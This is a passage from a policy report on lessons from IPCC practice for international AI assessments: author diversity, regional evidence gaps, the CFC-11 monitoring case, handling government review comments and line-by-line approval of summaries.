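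Paying for authors' time has the most direct support from authors, since lack of time came first in their survey. No one has tested whether payment keeps people involved until the end. The cost would be modest for a small panel, since a quarter of 20 authors' working time for a year comes to five full-time salaries. The money should go to an author's employer in the South where possible, because otherwise the university may expect the same teaching as before. According to the 2025 draft, the IPCC's Trust Fund may be sending some of its money to Northern institutions.

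Giving authors from the Global South drafting roles costs the least and changes the text most directly. An organiser can name the summary's drafters at the start, with a fixed share from outside the frontier states, giving them a year to prepare instead of a few weeks. The *International AI Safety Report* could also invite some national nominees to write sections instead of commenting on them. Hughes's figures show how few countries draft the IPCC's summaries, but they can't show whether a different team would have written them differently.

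If an organiser can afford only one of these measures, drafting roles with some paid time seem like the best choice. A quota could fill the author list with people who have no time to write.

### The objection that balance lowers expertise

Some IPCC authors think the panel has already sacrificed too much expertise for geographical balance. One chapter leader in the Fourth Assessment complained that half of the chapter's lead authors were not competent and blamed "politically correct" appointments. A lead author from a developing country said that they and others from the South had been "out of our intellectual depth". These are individual complaints from a 2010 questionnaire, but the second is hard to dismiss as Northern prejudice.

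The usual measures of expertise partly reflect money and language. Hughes cites a study of the main science index which found that 66% of all its journals, and 85% of its social science journals, came from English-speaking countries. The United States spends more than 2.5% of its national income on research, while no country in sub-Saharan Africa spends more than 1%. A citation count can therefore rank a good hydrologist in Niger below an average one in Colorado, even for a chapter on rivers in the Sahel.

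Organisers should choose authors for particular questions. Knowledge of how companies train and test frontier models is concentrated in a few places, and appointing someone without it to write that chapter would harm both the text and the author's standing. The same person may be the best available author on AI in rural clinics. Matching authors to questions is easier if the outline includes questions that people outside the frontier states know well.

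The IPCC has about four nominees for every place, so it can usually balance its author teams without accepting weak candidates, though some regions and subjects have fewer nominees. Masson-Delmotte argues that a mixed team makes an assessment more rigorous because its members know different literatures and challenge each other's assumptions. That is plausible, but neither side of the dispute has compared the error rates or reviews of chapters with more and less varied teams, and both rely mostly on what participants remember about each other.

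### Whether national authors make governments trust a report

None of the studies described here shows that adding a country's authors raises its government's trust in an assessment. Ho-Lem and colleagues counted authors, Corbera and colleagues traced their networks, and Hughes examined who has power inside the IPCC, but none measured what governments believed before and after their scientists took part.

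Standring comes closest to making the claim, arguing that governments accept IPCC reports at least partly because they think the authors represent a range of views, especially the South's. He quotes a contributor who said that one could "get half a dozen white European men to write it", but that it would have a fraction of the impact. This is an insider's judgment about governments, as was Bolin's warning that developing countries did not trust reports made without them. Both may be right, but Brazilian officials distrusted a report that had Brazilian authors, and Russian officials did not need Russian authors to trust one.

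A researcher could use the IPCC's selection process to test whether having an author makes a government trust the report more. Many nominees narrowly miss being chosen, so the researcher could compare governments whose nominee just got in with governments whose nominee just missed, and ask officials in both groups how far they trust the report. This would be a better test than comparing all governments that have authors with all those that have none, because the governments with authors are richer and already more involved in climate policy. Even then, a government might use its author mainly to pass on its own comments, and it could influence the text without trusting it.

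A firmer reason to recruit more widely is that local experts catch mistakes, as Brazilian experts did with the missing firewood figures. These corrections improve a report even if the experts' government doesn't trust it.

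## Filling gaps in regional evidence and expertise

Recruiting authors from more countries helps little where nobody has done the research, because an author from Niger can correct a wrong figure for the Sahel only if somebody has measured the right one. India could challenge the American estimate of its methane emissions because Indian laboratories had taken measurements at 17 sites. Few governments outside the frontier states could use their own measurements to challenge a claim about AI.

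### Where climate research is thin

*Machine learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies* (Callaghan, Schleussner and colleagues, 2021) used a language model to measure how unevenly researchers have studied the effects of climate change. The team screened 2,629 abstracts by hand to train the model, which then sorted 601,677 publications found by searching two large databases. It classed about 100,000 of them as studies of observed impacts (uncertainty range about 63,000 to 163,000). A second program picked out the places named in titles and abstracts. The team then divided the globe into grid cells and counted the studies for each, with a study of a whole continent adding only a little to any one cell.

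Comparing study counts with temperature and rainfall records shows that 23% of people in low-income countries live where human influence has detectably changed the climate but few studies look at the effects, compared with 3% in high-income countries. The difference grows with a stricter standard. In high-income countries, 81% of people live in areas with a detectable human influence and at least 20 studies, compared with 17% in low-income countries.

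The climate has measurably changed in parts of West Africa, but there is little research on the effects. In central sub-Saharan Africa, one research team could not link temperature or rainfall trends to human influence and found few impact studies. Missing weather records may be one reason.

Callaghan and colleagues think the empty cells on their map mostly reflect a lack of study, though a reader could mistake them for places without harm. They warn that the map is no substitute for expert judgement. The databases they searched index few local-language journals, so the gap in research is probably somewhat smaller than the map shows, but an assessment author would have trouble finding those studies too.

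According to Gebeily, in *Climate science struggles with 'blind spots' in developing nations*, the IPCC reviewed more than 14,000 papers for the first volume of its Sixth Assessment and acknowledged that the data were spread unevenly across the world. It wrote that studies from developing countries were often not peer-reviewed, not available in English and confined to a single country, and that researchers tend to choose regions and topics that interest the global North.

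The Sixth Assessment's chapter on Africa, published in 2022, attributed much of the problem to funding. Between 1990 and 2019, research on Africa received 3.8% of the world's climate research funding. European and North American institutions got 78% of that, and African institutions got 14.5%, or about half of one per cent of the world total. Appointing more African authors does not change how research is funded.

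### How scientists traced a banned chemical to eastern China

The best-known case of cheating on the ozone treaty shows how gaps in measurement affect a dispute between governments. The treaty had banned production of CFC-11, a chemical used to expand insulating foam, worldwide by 2010, so emissions should have kept falling. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, with Dutch and British colleagues, reported that they had risen. NRDC's *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky* puts emissions after 2012 at 25% above their 2002 to 2012 average. Remote monitoring stations can detect a worldwide rise like this but can locate its source only roughly.

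Investigators on the ground from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-governmental organisation, were the first to identify companies using CFC-11. They contacted 25 Chinese companies that made foam or its raw materials. Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). In June 2018, UNEP (2018) called for decisive action against illegal production, but also for more research into other possible causes.

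A year later Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China, using measurements from stations at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma in Japan. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers explain that the readings pointed to a source nearby. They then ran four computer models that use weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution travel, and all four pointed to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more between 2014 and 2017 than between 2008 and 2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes, which accounted for 40% to 60% of the global increase.

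Rigby's team could not say where the rest came from, because most of the other possible sources were too far from any station. The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* lists ten places where new stations would fill major gaps. The five priorities are southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and the southern half of South America. The others are in Algeria, Mexico, Ecuador, Russia and Nigeria. If the illegal factories had been in one of these regions, scientists would have known that someone was cheating but might never have found out where.

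### China's response

China's environment ministry disputed the finding. Hou (2019), in *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*, reported that one of the ministry's centres had checked the foam industry's output against its use of legal chemicals and concluded that CFC-11 could not have been used on a large scale. Figures from Caixin help explain the doubt. About ten tonnes go into products for every tonne released, so extra emissions of 7,000 tonnes would imply about 70,000 tonnes of use a year, more than China's whole production quota of just over 60,000 tonnes for the legal substitute.

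Yao Bo, a researcher at China's weather service, praised the skill of Rigby's team but said there were too few stations and they measured too rarely. The criticism was fair, since the team had itself said that with so few stations it was hard to locate sources more precisely than by province. Rigby replied that the true increase could be larger or smaller than estimated, but that a much smaller one could hardly explain the measurements.

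Chinese officials acted on the problem while contesting its size. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) reproduces the government's account, in which inspectors visited 1,172 companies between August and October 2018 and fined six for illegal use. The authorities destroyed three illegal production sites. From June 2019 the ministry stationed supervisors at all 16 plants that produce carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, as a by-product. It also planned a Chinese monitoring network, due to begin measuring in 2022, that would answer Yao's objection.

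*A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021), by a team that again included Rigby, used the same two stations that had revealed the problem and found that eastern China's emissions had returned to their pre-2013 level by 2019. This gave China independent evidence in its favour.

China could dispute the exact figure, but it could not easily dismiss readings taken outside its borders and analysed separately by several research groups. It was also under pressure because journalists and campaigners had named factories and because it was already bound by a treaty that banned the chemical. An AI assessment would usually have neither that publicity nor a treaty behind it.

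### What a new monitoring station needs

The parties to the Montreal Protocol then set aside $400,000 for 2025 to evaluate sites for the missing stations (*Decision XXXVI/1*). They also stressed the importance of consulting a country before taking trial measurements there. Consulting first is courteous, and it makes it harder for a government to dismiss the data later as foreign spying.

An EU-funded pilot on Bhola Island in Bangladesh shows what filling a regional gap in evidence involves. Staff collected air in flasks with the help of the University of Dhaka, and the University of Bristol analysed the samples from February 2023 to June 2025. The Secretariat reports that a site needs about two years of measurements before scientists can trust the results, and that customs and transport can cause delays. The site also needs a tower at least 30 metres high and, above all, a competent and willing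 local partner.

According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Seventh* (2025), a daily flask station would cost between $548,000 and $1.4 million over five years. A station that analyses air on the spot would cost between $1.1 million and $2.4 million. Ten stations of both kinds would cost $10 million to $25 million, including management. Sharing a tower or building with another network could cut the cost, so the Secretariat has been talking to the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, whose planned network has 321 stations in nearly 90 countries.

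The Secretariat's advisers also want to pair each institution in a developing country with an experienced one elsewhere, so that each learns from the other. Bhola only partly met this aim, because the chemical analysis stayed in Britain. A government that distrusts foreign laboratories might still object.

A gap can also reopen after someone has paid to fill it. In September 2026, the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

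### Letting both sides do the research

Governments that distrust each other's data can also gather data together. In the early 1980s Norway and Sweden blamed British power stations for acid rain that was killing fish in their lakes, and the British electricity industry doubted the link. In 1983 the Royal Society and the Norwegian and Swedish academies of science set up the Surface Waters Acidification Programme. Britain's state electricity and coal boards paid about £5 million for it, but the academies ran the research.

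Some of the most persuasive evidence came from lake sediment. Different species of diatoms, which are microscopic algae, live in water of different acidity, and their remains build up in lake beds year by year. By identifying the species in each layer, scientists could reconstruct a lake's past acidity and show that it had risen as industry grew.

By 1986, four years before the programme ended, the electricity board had proposed fitting sulphur-removal equipment at some of its power stations, and the government had agreed. The research probably helped, though the European Community was also pressing Britain to cut emissions. Many Scandinavians had seen the programme as a way to put off action, and it did give the board a reason to wait for several years. Organisers of a joint study can limit that risk by fixing an end date and having governments agree on interim measures at the start.

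European governments later also shared a computer model called RAINS, developed at an international institute near Vienna with members from both sides of the Cold War divide. It linked each country's emissions to where the pollution fell, how much the ecosystems there could tolerate and what cuts would cost. Governments supplied and checked the data on their own energy use and ecosystems, so an official who disliked a result could first look at the national figures behind it.

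Negotiators used the RAINS model to prepare the 1994 sulphur protocol, aiming to close 60% of the gap between acid fallout and what ecosystems could tolerate. The model's results did not determine the outcome. Britain agreed to cut its sulphur emissions by 80%, but only by 2010, with a 50% cut due by 2000.

No agreed equation links AI systems to harm in the way one links chimney emissions to acid in lakes, so a model like RAINS that covers all AI risks is unlikely. A shared model might work for a narrow question, such as losses from AI-assisted fraud, if each central bank supplied its own data. The acid rain programme is easier to copy than RAINS. An institute in a frontier state and a university in Ghana could test the same AI model together, provided they agree on the method and on what would count as a failure before either sees the results.

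### What most governments lack on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings, and that economic studies over-represent large firms and formal jobs. Findings do not transfer reliably even between rich countries. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. Neither result is much help in predicting AI's effects on employment in Senegal, where most people work informally.

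Safety tests are scarce in most languages. More than 1,000 languages already have the digital material needed for useful AI, according to the panel, but models work well in few of them. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", an error that an English-language test would not reveal.

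Government AI safety institutes have begun jointly testing models in several languages. In 2025 Singapore led an exercise with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. The participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both people and another AI model judged the answers.

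The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied, so governments still need speakers of each language to check automatic marking. The participants also found that literal translation was not enough, because prompts had to make sense in the local culture. The exercise covered only about 1% of the languages that the UN panel considers ready for AI, and Kiswahili was the only African language tested. But Kenya helped run the exercise, so its government has experts who know how the results were produced.

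A count of AI incidents by country may show where reporting works best instead of where AI does most harm. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of AI incidents, and the European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious ones. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to empty mobile-money accounts in western Kenya, and the victims complain only to their phone company, the case will probably not appear in any of these records.

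The companies that run AI systems hold most of the data on how people use them. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but developers have no common standard for analysing their records while protecting users' privacy. A ministry cannot look up how many citizens ask a chatbot for medical advice, or in which languages. If people download an open model and run it themselves, even its developer cannot see how they use it.

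Few countries have the computing power to fill these gaps alone. The panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries together had 10%. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a university can do useful work with modest equipment. For many institutes, access is the bigger obstacle, because they cannot test a model unless its developer lets them use it.

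### Evidence that the companies hold

AI assessors depend heavily on the companies they assess. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, developers largely design the methods for testing their own models, and government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share. The law requires some disclosures, but the panel thinks assurance rests largely on developers' goodwill without the kind of independent testing that medicines and aircraft undergo.

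Developers set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release widely, and no outside body verifies them. Some have begun to restrict models that exceed these thresholds. This may be wise, but it makes the models governments worry about most the hardest for a regional institute to examine.

The CFC-11 investigators got around this problem by detecting the factories' hidden production from gas that the wind carried to Jeju. Outsiders can similarly test how a released AI model behaves, but failed internal tests, unreported incidents and models still in development leave no comparable trace outside the company.

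Models with published weights are the easiest to examine, since an institute in Dakar can run one without anyone's permission. Companies in China, Europe and the United Arab Emirates have all released such models. But anyone can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot stop them. Advising developers to publish all their weights so that more countries could run tests would expose more models to this risk. Supervised access to a closed model is safer, though the institute then depends on the company's consent.

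Assessors can show where they depend on company evidence by marking each important finding as company evidence only, company evidence that outsiders have reproduced, or independent evidence. They can also publish the questions they sent to each developer and say which ones it declined to answer. A doubtful ministry could then see which conclusions depend on trusting the developers. Publishing refusals might make developers answer less freely, but it would also give them a reason to avoid refusing more questions than their competitors.

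Customers are a second source of evidence. The ozone treaty's technical experts learned a great deal from companies that bought CFCs, and AI has similar buyers in every country. A bank in Nairobi knows how often a foreign model wrongly blocks a payment, and a hospital in Lima knows which machine translations its nurses had to correct. When ministries buy AI systems, they could secure some of this evidence through contracts that let them test the system in local languages and require the seller to report failures. A small country has little bargaining power alone, so several health ministries might insist on the same terms.

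### Remedies by cost and speed

The times and costs below are rough estimates for a yearly AI assessment.

| Remedy | Time | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the gaps by country | Weeks | Very low | Opponents can quote the gaps |
| Map existing studies by machine | A few months | Low | Misses unpublished and local work |
| Commission regional studies | 9 to 18 months | Moderate | The assessors may seem to order their own evidence |
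| Build shared tests in local languages | About a year, then regular updates | Moderate | Models may learn the published questions |
| Obtain model access for regional institutes | Unpredictable | Low in money | Depends on the developers |
| Build regional computing centres | Several years | High | Too slow for the next few reports |

The first step should be to state the gaps, because this needs no new research. The UN panel's preliminary report already names the subjects on which evidence is weak, but it does not break the gaps down by country. A short table could show where the data behind each main finding came from. A reader in Ghana would then see that a conclusion about jobs rested on data from American and Danish workers.

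Callaghan and colleagues' method, which uses software to classify studies, could produce the table. The panel already has a partial example in its map of language resources, which scores each country by the availability of datasets and AI models in its people's native languages. A similar map of safety tests, incidents and economic studies would show funders where the next study would add most. People who read the local languages should check a sample of the classifications, since the software may classify studies in English more accurately.

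Commissioned studies must appear before the assessment's literature deadline to be cited. IIED's *Engaging meaningfully with Indigenous Knowledges to transform IPCC assessments*, a 2026 briefing based on interviews with nine assessment authors, suggests planning special journal issues ahead of that deadline. It also describes how Sixth Assessment authors, who had too little published material on Indigenous knowledge, produced a separate compendium that the assessment could cite and that kept the contributors' names on their work.

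An AI panel could do the same with reports from regulators, hospitals and consumer groups that will never appear in a journal. It should have outside editors choose and review the papers, since critics will otherwise say the panel ordered the findings it wanted. The money should go to institutions in the region wherever they can do the work. Otherwise most of the grant for a study of AI in African clinics could stay in Europe and North America, as has happened with African climate research.

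Tests in local languages would stay useful for longer than a single study, because institutes could run them on each new model. The main technical difficulty is that models can memorise published questions, so researchers increasingly keep their questions private. Regional institutes could hold the private questions for their own languages. Developers that wanted to show that a model was safe in Hausa would then have to ask an institute in Nigeria to test it, and the institute could offer the testing in return for access.

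Access will probably take the longest to negotiate, even though it costs little. Organisers could start with one or two accredited institutes in each region and ask developers to give them the same access before release that they give the British or American institute. If a company refuses, the organisers can report the refusal in the assessment and limit its conclusions to what the institutes could test.

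Governments that dislike a finding will use openly stated gaps against it. Chinese officials did so when they pointed to the shortage of stations. But Rigby's team had already published its margin of error and the reasons for it, so other governments learned little from the objection. The objection also suggested a remedy, more stations, which China itself then planned to adopt.

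## Handling governments' comments on the draft

A ministry can read a draft assessment and object to it even if it has no author on the assessment and no studies of its own. Every IPCC member government has this right, and using it costs far less than running a research programme. But most governments do not use it, and authors accept some governments' comments more often than others'.

### From draft to published reply

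The IPCC has three formal rounds of written review, two on the chapters and one on the summary for policymakers. Governments take part in the last two rounds. *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments* (Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. Anyone can register as an expert reviewer of the chapters by declaring relevant knowledge and publications. Reviewers sign their comments. Staff collect the comments in tables, and the chapter's authors must answer each one, explaining what they changed or why they changed nothing. At least two review editors per chapter check that the authors have considered every substantive comment. The IPCC publishes the comments and replies once the report is out.

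The IPCC's Fifth Assessment volume on climate impacts drew 48,142 comments on its chapters over two rounds of review, but only 33 governments took part. In the Fourth and Fifth Assessments, developed countries that supplied expert reviewers sent around 30 each on average, while developing countries that did so sent fewer than four.

Reviewers also tire as they read, with about 35% of comments concerning the first quarter of a chapter and only 18% the last. The first draft of the chapter on Central and South America received 391 comments, almost half of them from the IPCC's own staff. A ministry with one spare week could therefore do more good by reviewing the later parts of a regional chapter than the opening pages.

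Palutikof and colleagues, many of whom had helped to run earlier assessments, judged the review process fit for purpose. In four sample chapters, about 70% of comments dealt with the science, the sources or the policy wording, and the rest with style or minor corrections. The team did not study the chapter authors' replies, so it could not say whether they treated all reviewers alike.

### What authors did with 4,954 comments

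Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, tested this on the summary of the IPCC's 2022 report on limiting climate change. Governments and the European Union had sent 4,954 comments on a draft of about 40 pages. Two research assistants compared the text before and after the review. They counted a comment as incorporated if the IPCC authors made any change that addressed its point, even in different words, and recorded separately whether the IPCC authors deleted text. The assistants agreed on 86% of the judgments about incorporation and 94% of those about deletion, and Crippa and Bayer settled the rest. Crippa and Bayer dropped the European Union's comments, purely editorial comments, and comments that covered several passages or made several points, which left 3,646.

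Authors incorporated about 31% of these comments and deleted text in response to about 8%. The rates were higher for comments from the United States (37% and 12%), Germany (37% and 10%) and Australia (43% and 9%). All three countries had many authors on the report, but Belgium and Saint Lucia also had high success rates with few authors or none.

Crippa and Bayer then looked at who had handled each comment. Every paragraph of the summary cites the chapters it draws on, so they could identify the responsible authors and count how many worked in the commenting country. For example, the United States asked why solar power supplied half as much electricity as onshore wind from the same capacity. The figure it asked about drew on two chapters with 24 authors, four of them at American institutions. The authors rewrote the caption to explain that wind turbines produce about twice as much from the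 same capacity.

The researchers' statistical model compares comments on the same part of the summary and adjusts for each country's overall success rate. For each additional percentage point of the author team that came from a government's own country, the authors were 0.7 points more likely to incorporate its comment. British academics made up 12% of the team behind a paragraph on energy demand, which raised the British government's predicted chance of success on that paragraph by about nine points. Increasing the share of academics from a government's country from zero to about a third raised the predicted chance from 43% to 63%. Both figures are above the overall average of 31%, so the 20-point difference is more informative than either level.

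The link was weaker for deletions, and it shrank to 0.2 points when the researchers counted only the authors named on the summary. They found no clear link for authors employed by ministries, companies or international organisations, and concluded that governments were probably not giving orders to their own staff. They think academics favour their home governments to help their careers, because governments make appointments and set research funding priorities.

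### Why the link may not be favouritism

The main result is a correlation, because nobody assigned authors or comments at random. The model controls for general differences between countries, such as fluency in English or the size of ministries, and for differences between passages, but it cannot control for a country's strength in one subject. Suppose Britain has unusually good researchers on energy demand. Some join the chapter team, others help officials write the British comments, and the comments succeed because they are right.

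Crippa and Bayer checked the length, readability and technical vocabulary of the comments, none of which shows whether a comment is correct. They also found that governments did not aim their comments at passages written by their own countries' authors. This makes it less likely that governments were exploiting their ties to those authors, but it does not rule out that their comments were better. Because Crippa and Bayer treat the draft before government review as roughly what the text would be if based on science alone, their measure cannot distinguish correcting a real mistake from doing a political favour.

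A survey in late 2025 invited all 1,201 IPCC authors from the last two assessments, and 225 took part. About 60% of respondents had joined partly to become more visible in their field, and 26% to build a record for future appointments. Two-thirds said that IPCC reports matter for national research strategies and funding priorities. Almost half had faced a conflict between the report's integrity and promoting their own research, or had heard colleagues describe one. These answers make it plausible that career concerns lead authors to accept weak comments, but they don't show that anyone did so. Some respondents insisted that authors judge comments on merit, while another wrote that authors "might fear retaliation".

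In an experiment within the survey, authors read six invented IPCC statements, each with an invented government comment, and said whether they would change the text. The researchers attributed half of the comments to the respondent's own government and half to randomly chosen other governments. The 167 authors who answered were about five percentage points less likely to change the text when the comment was attributed to their own government, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 19 who worked outside universities and research institutes, the drop was 18 to 19 percentage points, but that group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

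Crippa and Bayer suggest that respondents held back because they were deciding alone, with researchers watching, and had no full report to justify a choice. Real authors decide in teams and can point to the chapters. This explanation is reasonable, but they thought of it after seeing the result and have not tested it. They calculate that they would have needed about 400 respondents to detect an effect of the size they observed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against favouritism, and the 2022 comments are moderate evidence for it.

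### Sending more comments or having more accepted

Even if authors favour their own governments, the number of comments a government sends matters more. A rough calculation multiplies the number of comments sent by the share that authors incorporated. The United States sent 540 comments and India sent 172. The table uses an assumed rate of 31%, the average, for India and for a hypothetical small island state that sent 100 comments.

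| Government | Comments sent | Share accepted | Comments accepted | If the share were 37% | If it sent 540 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 540 | 37% | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| India | 172 | 31% (assumed) | 53 | 64 | 167 |
| Small island state | 100 (assumed) | 31% (assumed) | 31 | 37 | 167 |

India would gain about 10 accepted comments by matching the American success rate and 114 by matching the number of comments the United States sent. The difference in the number sent accounts for 78% to 93% of the gap of 147 accepted comments between the two countries, depending on which factor one changes first. For the island state, the range is 81% to 96%. India's real success rate may differ from the average, but it would have to be below 12% for India to gain more from matching the American rate than from sending 540 comments.

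The calculation treats all comments as equal, although deleting a figure matters more than rewording a caption. It also assumes that India's 540th comment would be as good as its first. Still, a government that sends no comments gains nothing, however high the acceptance rate, and only 42 of the IPCC's 195 member governments commented on the 2022 draft.

Some governments send no comments because they lack staff. Only 19 developing countries and economies in transition replied to an IPCC survey cited in Hughes's *The Politics of Approval*, and six of them (31.6%) had carried out no national review of any part of the Third or Fourth Assessment. The figure for developed countries was 12.5%. Hughes thinks the true share for the first group is probably higher. Delegates from governments that did no review can make only general remarks in the line-by-line session that follows.

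### Which governments try to change the text

Governments also comment to protect their interests. In *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, an earlier study of the same comments, Bayer and Crippa (2025) found that countries with more oil wealth per person sent more comments, even after allowing for national income, research strength and delegation size. The size of the effect is less certain. Their simplest model predicts about 13 comments from Saudi Arabia on each of the summary's 40 parts, or some 500 in all, but they count only 202 in their later paper.

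Other interests affected which passages governments commented on. Countries with large industries were more likely to comment on capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, and countries with large farm sectors were more likely to comment on land use. The draft said that industry should use carbon capture "for remaining CO2", meaning the emissions left after other measures. Norway, an oil producer, asked the authors to delete those words, while Saint Lucia wanted a note on the technology's possible drawbacks. Argentina asked the authors to replace "plant-based diets" with "low carbon options". The authors did not make Norway's change or Argentina's.

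A government's comment can be correct even if the government has an interest in what the report says. Bayer and Crippa point out that some governments comment to make a global report reflect local conditions. Authors have to check each comment against the evidence, and a ministry reading the final report needs to see how they did so.

### Who reviewed the AI reports

Outside experts read early drafts of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, according to Bengio and colleagues. A consolidated draft then went to the national nominees, a group of senior academic advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The 18 company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which build the kinds of models the report assesses. About 30 civil society organisations took part, including the African Centre for Technology Studies and Digital Futures Lab. The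 writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate".

Governments not on the list of nominees had no formal part in this review. Some reviewing organisations, including SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute, also employed people who wrote the report, a tie similar to the one between IPCC authors and their home governments. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it does not show that any writer favoured a colleague's comment.

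The description of the process names the reviewers but does not mention publishing their comments or the writers' replies, so readers cannot learn from it what OpenAI or the Kenyan nominee asked for, or which requests the writers refused. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* refers to procedures that include a commitment to "openness of process". Publishing the replies would be a natural way to meet that commitment.

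The UN AI panel's members wrote its preliminary report themselves. It is unclear whether governments, companies or civil society groups commented on the draft, or whether the panel published any comments. In Tech Policy Press, Tucker and colleagues objected that neither the report nor the panel's organisational documents address its independence from industry and states. Publishing comments would partly answer that objection, because readers could see who had tried to influence the text and how far they succeeded. The obvious place to start is the 2027 report, which the United Nations (2026) describes as the panel's first comprehensive one.

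### Safeguards for AI assessments

Nobody has compared ways of handling comments on an AI assessment, so the following measures are inferences from the climate evidence.

Both AI bodies could publish every comment with the name of the government or company that sent it and a short reply citing the relevant section. In the Fifth Assessment, the IPCC removed most country names from the published comments on the final draft of its summary on limiting climate change, which made it hard to check whether authors had treated governments equally. Crippa and Bayer could study the 2022 comments because they were published with the names. A team should sign each reply, so that no single author has to face an angry government.

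If the UN panel received as many comments as the IPCC did in 2022, each of its 40 members would have to answer about 124. A limit of 60 comments per government would halve that, even if 42 governments used their full allowance. It would also narrow the gap between governments in the number of comments accepted. At the rates in the table, the United States would have 22 accepted, and India and the island state 19 each. Governments could evade the limit by packing several points into one comment or asking allies to send some. Authors might also miss useful corrections from the countries that know most, though scientists could still send those as individual reviewers.

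Several authors from different countries should decide on each comment, but this may not be enough, since the IPCC's teams are already mixed. A stricter rule would let authors who work in the commenting country explain the comment but leave the decision to the others. On the UN panel, this would seldom exclude more than a few people. The rule should also cover employers, so that the four members who work for American technology companies do not decide on comments from their own firms. If authors now accept more comments from their own country only because those comments are better, the rule would do little harm, because their colleagues could also recognise a good correction.

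Some governments will still disagree with the outcome. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested an advisory council that could add footnotes recording dissent and change the wording by a two-thirds majority. Footnotes alone would fit the UN panel better, because they would record objections without giving anyone outside the panel control of its findings.

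The calculation for India suggests that helping small ministries to comment would narrow the gap between governments more than the stricter rule on who decides. The IPCC's experience offers two models. In 2018, before the review of a special report on land, organisers ran a free online course for African reviewers. Reviewers registered under African countries then made up 16% of the total, and the course's evaluator attributed about half of them to the course. Not everyone who takes such a course sends comments, but a training session in Suva, Fiji, on an IPCC chapter about small islands ended with the participants submitting their comments as a group.

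A regional organisation could bring together officials from ten ministries for two days to review a draft AI report and give each ministry a different section, including the later ones that reviewers tend to skip. The group could then send one set of comments, or each ministry could send its own.

Personal contacts also help bring in reviewers. The IPCC's group on limiting climate change had 61 Dutch expert reviewers when one of its co-chairs came from the Netherlands, and 21 in the next assessment. The number of German reviewers rose from 30 to 77 when a German became co-chair. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has members listed under Senegal and under Saint Kitts and Nevis, who could call ministries in West Africa and the Caribbean before the next draft goes out.

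## Deciding whether governments approve the summary

When governments submit written comments, the authors still decide what the text says. The IPCC then gives governments more power through line-by-line approval, a session in which they must agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers. Organisers of AI assessments have to decide whether to do the same. Line-by-line approval can commit governments to a report, but some findings may be removed in the process.

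Governments' power over wording covers only the summary. They "accept" the full report without debating it line by line, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014). Whatever they delete from the summary stays in the chapters and in a longer technical summary.

### Inside an approval session

After the last round of government comments, the drafting authors have about two weeks to revise the summary, which is usually about 30 pages long. Governments often receive the final version a day before the session, and sometimes only an hour before. Hughes explains in *The Politics of Approval* that the co-chairs choose this moment carefully, because sending the text early gives delegates time to prepare strong objections, but sending it late may lead them to spend the first morning complaining.

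An in-person session lasts about five days. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing a screen that shows the text. The working group's two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, run the meeting, though the one from the developed country usually does most of the chairing. When a section comes up for discussion, its authors join them on the podium and explain the evidence for it.

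The chair then opens a sentence for comment. A delegate might argue that it is unclear, that it overstates the evidence, or that it tells governments what to do, which the IPCC's mandate forbids. The chair asks for specific new wording, and the authors judge whether it still matches the underlying chapter. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that the IPCC could not change a statement against the authors' will without severe criticism. But the chairs press authors hard to compromise.

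If a few delegates remain unhappy, the chair sends them and the authors to a "huddle", an informal talk at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many do, the chair sets up a contact group, a formal meeting in another room that can last for days. Two government delegates chair it, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. Delegates sometimes phone a minister or send home a photograph of the proposed wording. Any compromise returns to the full session, which passes a sentence when nobody asks to speak. A government that missed the contact group can reopen the argument there.

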